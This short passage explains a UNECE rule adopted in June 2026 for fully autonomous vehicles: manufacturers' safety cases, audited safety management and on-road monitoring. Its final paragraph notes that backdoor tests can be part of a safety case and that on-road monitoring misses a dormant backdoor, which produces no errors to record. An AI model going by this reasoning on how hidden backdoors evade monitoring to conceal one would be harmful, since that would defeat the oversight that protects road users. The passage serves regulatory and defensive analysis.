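Driverless vehicles will also face a newer rule, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists it as number 185. Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, and monitor how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). The draft relied more on this evidence than on strict pass-or-fail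 tests, according to notes from a March meeting, also on GlobalAutoRegs.

Under that approach, a manufacturer can include a label audit or a backdoor test in its safety case, and an auditor can ask for one. Monitoring on the road is a weaker safeguard because a dormant backdoor causes no errors that monitoring could record.
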